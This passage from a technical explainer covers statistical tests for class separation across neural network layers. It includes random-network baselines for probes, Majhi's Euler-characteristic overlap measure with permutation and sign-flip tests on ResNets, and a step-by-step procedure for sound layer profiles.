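Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues proved a general version in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021). Two random layers with rectifiers, if wide enough, make two classes linearly separable with high probability, provided that both classes are bounded and at least some distance $\delta$ apart. The border between them can be arbitrarily intricate. For finite sets of inputs, the result holds even if the labels are arbitrary. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (2022) shows that one sufficiently wide random layer is enough.

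The proof by Dirksen and colleagues can require extremely wide layers. For finite sets, the width of the first layer grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, but the width of the second grows as a power of that number, with an exponent that rises steeply as $\delta$ shrinks. They expect much narrower layers to suffice, because other proofs show that networks can memorise arbitrary labels with only about as many units as inputs.

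Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, extended the result to some classes that stretch to infinity and found an exception. In this exception, three parallel strips run endlessly to the right, with dogs in the middle strip and cats in the outer two. The strips have gaps between them, but random layers of any fixed depth and width fail to separate the classes. Far enough to the right, each random unit is either always on or always off, so the network applies only a linear transformation, which can't separate the middle strip from its two neighbours. This exception doesn't arise with pictures because pixel values are bounded.

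### Untrained networks as a baseline

Random layers can separate classes, so a probe that beats guessing is not evidence that training organised the layer. Waagen and colleagues compared trained with untrained networks in their 2019 study of the Henze-Penrose statistic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a test. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond.

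The test gives $B$ copies of the network new random weights and calculates the same score $s$ for each copy:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : s_b \ge s\}}{B + 1}$$

The numerator is the number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network, plus one. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

One experiment used linear probes on each layer of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Every layer did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomized copies of the model, although the later layers came closer to doing so. Another experiment used probes to identify parts of speech. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers did better than the randomized copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the vectors that represent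 single words, and random layers preserve it.

A third experiment therefore kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomised only the layers above them. Probes were trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layer. Most of what a probe found in the last layer was thus already present in the word vectors.

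### Majhi's permutation tests

Majhi applied tests of this kind throughout a study of layer profiles in 111 trained networks, most of them ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The study includes 52,650 measurements of pairs of classes, but only 42,570 are distinct because Majhi counted the last stage of each ResNet twice.

To measure how much two classes overlap, Majhi takes 200 images per class, reduces their activations to the five directions with the most variation, and puts a ball around every point. The balls around the cat images form one region and those around the dog images another. Majhi then computes the Euler characteristic of the overlap between these regions. In two dimensions, this is the number of pieces minus the number of holes, and higher dimensions add further terms. Adding up the absolute value of the Euler characteristic as the balls grow gives the overlap mass.

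To judge the result against chance, Majhi pools the 400 points, assigns the labels at random 199 times and recalculates the mass each time. The quotient is the actual mass divided by the average over the random labels. It is about 1 if the classes overlap as much as random groups and approaches 0 as they separate. The p-value uses the same formula as above but counts the random assignments whose overlap is no larger than the real one. Its smallest possible value is 1/200, or 0.005. On 500 datasets with meaningless labels, the test found separation at the 5% level in 6.4% of cases, which is within the margin of error.

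The measure is zero when the classes do not touch, but it can also be zero when they do. A ring-shaped overlap, for example, has one piece and one hole, so its Euler characteristic is zero. Majhi therefore also checked for touching classes with a measure of zero, and found none in the 52,650 measurements.

Real classes nearly always differ from random groups at every layer, so the more useful test compares two layers, or two moments in training. For this, Majhi divides the images into eight sets and calculates the change in overlap for each. If nothing has really changed, each of the eight differences $D_s$ is as likely to be positive as negative. There are 256 ways to choose their signs $\varepsilon_s$, and the p-value is the share of them that puts the average at least as far from zero as the real one, $\bar D$:

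$$p = \frac{1}{2^8}\,\#\left\{\varepsilon : \left|\tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{s}\varepsilon_s D_s\right| \ge |\bar D|\right\}$$

If all eight differences have the same sign, only 2 of the 256 combinations qualify, and $p$ is 0.008.

### A significant result in the wrong direction

Majhi used this paired test to follow five 20-layer ResNets through 80 epochs of training. Testing 45 pairs of classes at five points in each network, over 11 steps between saved versions, made 12,375 tests in total. The first version of the analysis, which used the raw overlap mass, gave 5,633 significant changes. In the first epoch, all 1,125 tests showed a significant increase in overlap, although the average quotient fell.

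The error came from the scale of the activations. The overlap mass is measured in units of length, like the norm of the mean difference. During the first epoch the activations spread out so much that the average mass for random labels in the last stage grew twentyfold. The test correctly detected a change, but in the size of the activations rather than the overlap of the classes. Late in training, the raw mass also made the first layer appear to be separating the classes, when its activations were only shrinking.

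Dividing the mass by the largest radius at each step removes the scale. The same tests then gave 2,707 significant changes, 2,026 of them decreases in overlap. In the first epoch, 485 pairs moved apart and 202 moved closer together.

These counts depend on the correction for multiple tests. Majhi used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is meant to keep the expected share of false findings below 5% but assumes that the tests depend on each other only in certain ways. A stricter method without this assumption left 254 of the 2,707 changes significant, all in the first epoch. The evidence is therefore much stronger for early separation than for the smaller group of changes after epoch 50, when the learning rate fell.

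An attempt to train for separation also failed because of scale. Majhi added a term to the loss that penalized activations of different classes for lying close together. The network reduced the penalty by enlarging all its activations. As the penalty grew stronger, the quotient rose from 0.159 to 0.344 and test accuracy fell from 92.0% to 86.5%. A corrected version of the penalty prevented the enlargement, but the networks then scattered each class more widely, and the overlap rose again.

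### Where the classes separated

The classes separated mostly in the deep layers. In a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the average quotient was 0.72 after the first layer and 0.63, 0.57 and 0.18 after the three stages. This holds on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, because the last stage also divided the quotient by about 3, while each earlier stage divided it by only about 1.1. In the 20-layer networks, training lowered the quotient from 0.78 to 0.16 in the last stage and only from 0.76 to 0.73 after the first layer.

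One exception was a small vision transformer, whose quotient fell to 0.31 at the sixth block and then rose to 0.39 by the end. A transformer pretrained on other images showed no such rise, and Majhi concludes that the small one had too little training data. However, the pretrained network was also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

An untrained 20-layer ResNet had a quotient of 0.744, almost the same as the 0.742 for raw pixels. In untrained networks, the permutation test already found 34 to 40 of the 45 class pairs significantly separated, so a significant result after the first layer of a trained network is weak evidence of an effect of training. Majhi also trained a network to memorise random labels. Its quotients stayed between 0.99 and 1.02 until the last stage, where they fell to 0.26 and all 45 pairs separated, so by this measure memorisation took place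 only at the end of the network.

To find out which training choices matter, Majhi trained 96 ResNets, three for each combination of four depths, two widths, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) on or off, and data augmentation (randomly cropping and mirroring the training pictures) on or off. Only augmentation increased the separation between classes relative to chance. It lowered the quotient in the last stage for 44 of the 45 pairs, from 0.230 to 0.171 on average, and raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

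Weight decay reduced the overlap mass in 1,743 of 2,160 tests, more often than augmentation did, but it also reduced the overlap between random groups. With weight decay, 32 pairs overlapped slightly more relative to chance. Accuracy still rose by 3.3 points, so a network can become more accurate without separating its classes further. Doubling the width changed the quotient for at most 6 pairs at any stage, and increasing the depth from 20 to 56 layers slightly raised it for some pairs.

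### Results from cheaper measures

Majhi admits that simpler measures often did as well as the quotient. One is the nearest-neighbour rate, the share of a point's five nearest neighbours that belong to the other class. On raw images of handwritten digits, the quotient for each pair of digits had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often a simple classifier confused them. The correlation was 0.86 for the nearest-neighbour rate, 0.83 for the error of a linear probe and 0.74 for the Fisher ratio. The nearest-neighbour rate also showed the classes separating at the same training epochs as the quotient did.

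Scores based on means and average distances gave 9,448 significant changes during training, 6,017 towards separation and 3,431 away from it. This is because they react when the class means drift, whether or not the overlap changes. The Fisher ratio is one of these scores and does not depend on scale, so removing the scale is not enough to make such a score follow the overlap. A sensitive test can also find significant changes that are too small to matter, which is a reason to report their size.

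The quotient explained only 34% of the variation in test accuracy across the 96 networks. The raw overlap mass explained 94%, apparently because the scale that distorted the paired tests is related to accuracy. A set of standard measures, mainly linear probes, explained 99%, and adding the overlap measures did not improve the prediction.

The overlap measure also works for three classes at once. In 97% of cases, the joint overlap of three classes, relative to chance, was no larger than that of their most overlapping pair. Unstructured data gave 83%, which makes the 97% less impressive, but the joint overlap was also much smaller relative to the pair's overlap than it was in unstructured data. BERT and GPT-2 showed the same pattern on texts sorted by topic.

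The measure requires too much computation above about six dimensions, and projecting onto five can make separate classes appear to overlap. In wide layers with many directions of variation, the projection loses most of the gap between classes. Majhi therefore limits the conclusions to small image classifiers and the two language models.

### A procedure for a sound profile

1. Choose the classes, the way of summarising each activation and the score before looking at the profile. Use the same inputs at every layer and equally many per class.
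2. Split the inputs into two halves, keeping related inputs together. At each layer, multiply the mean differences from the two halves and divide by the within-class spread, which removes the scale.
3. Shuffle the labels at least 199 times, using the same shuffled labels at every layer, and record the highest value of each shuffled profile. If more than 5% of these values reach the real peak, the peak may be due to chance.
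4. Run the same analysis on several untrained copies of the network. For a language model, also keep the trained word vectors and randomise only the layers above them.
5. To show that one layer separates the classes better than another, compare the two on at least six separate sets of inputs with the sign-flip test. With five sets, the p-value can't fall below 0.06. If the profile itself suggested the comparison, use new inputs.
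6. Rank filters on one half of the data and report their differences on the other.
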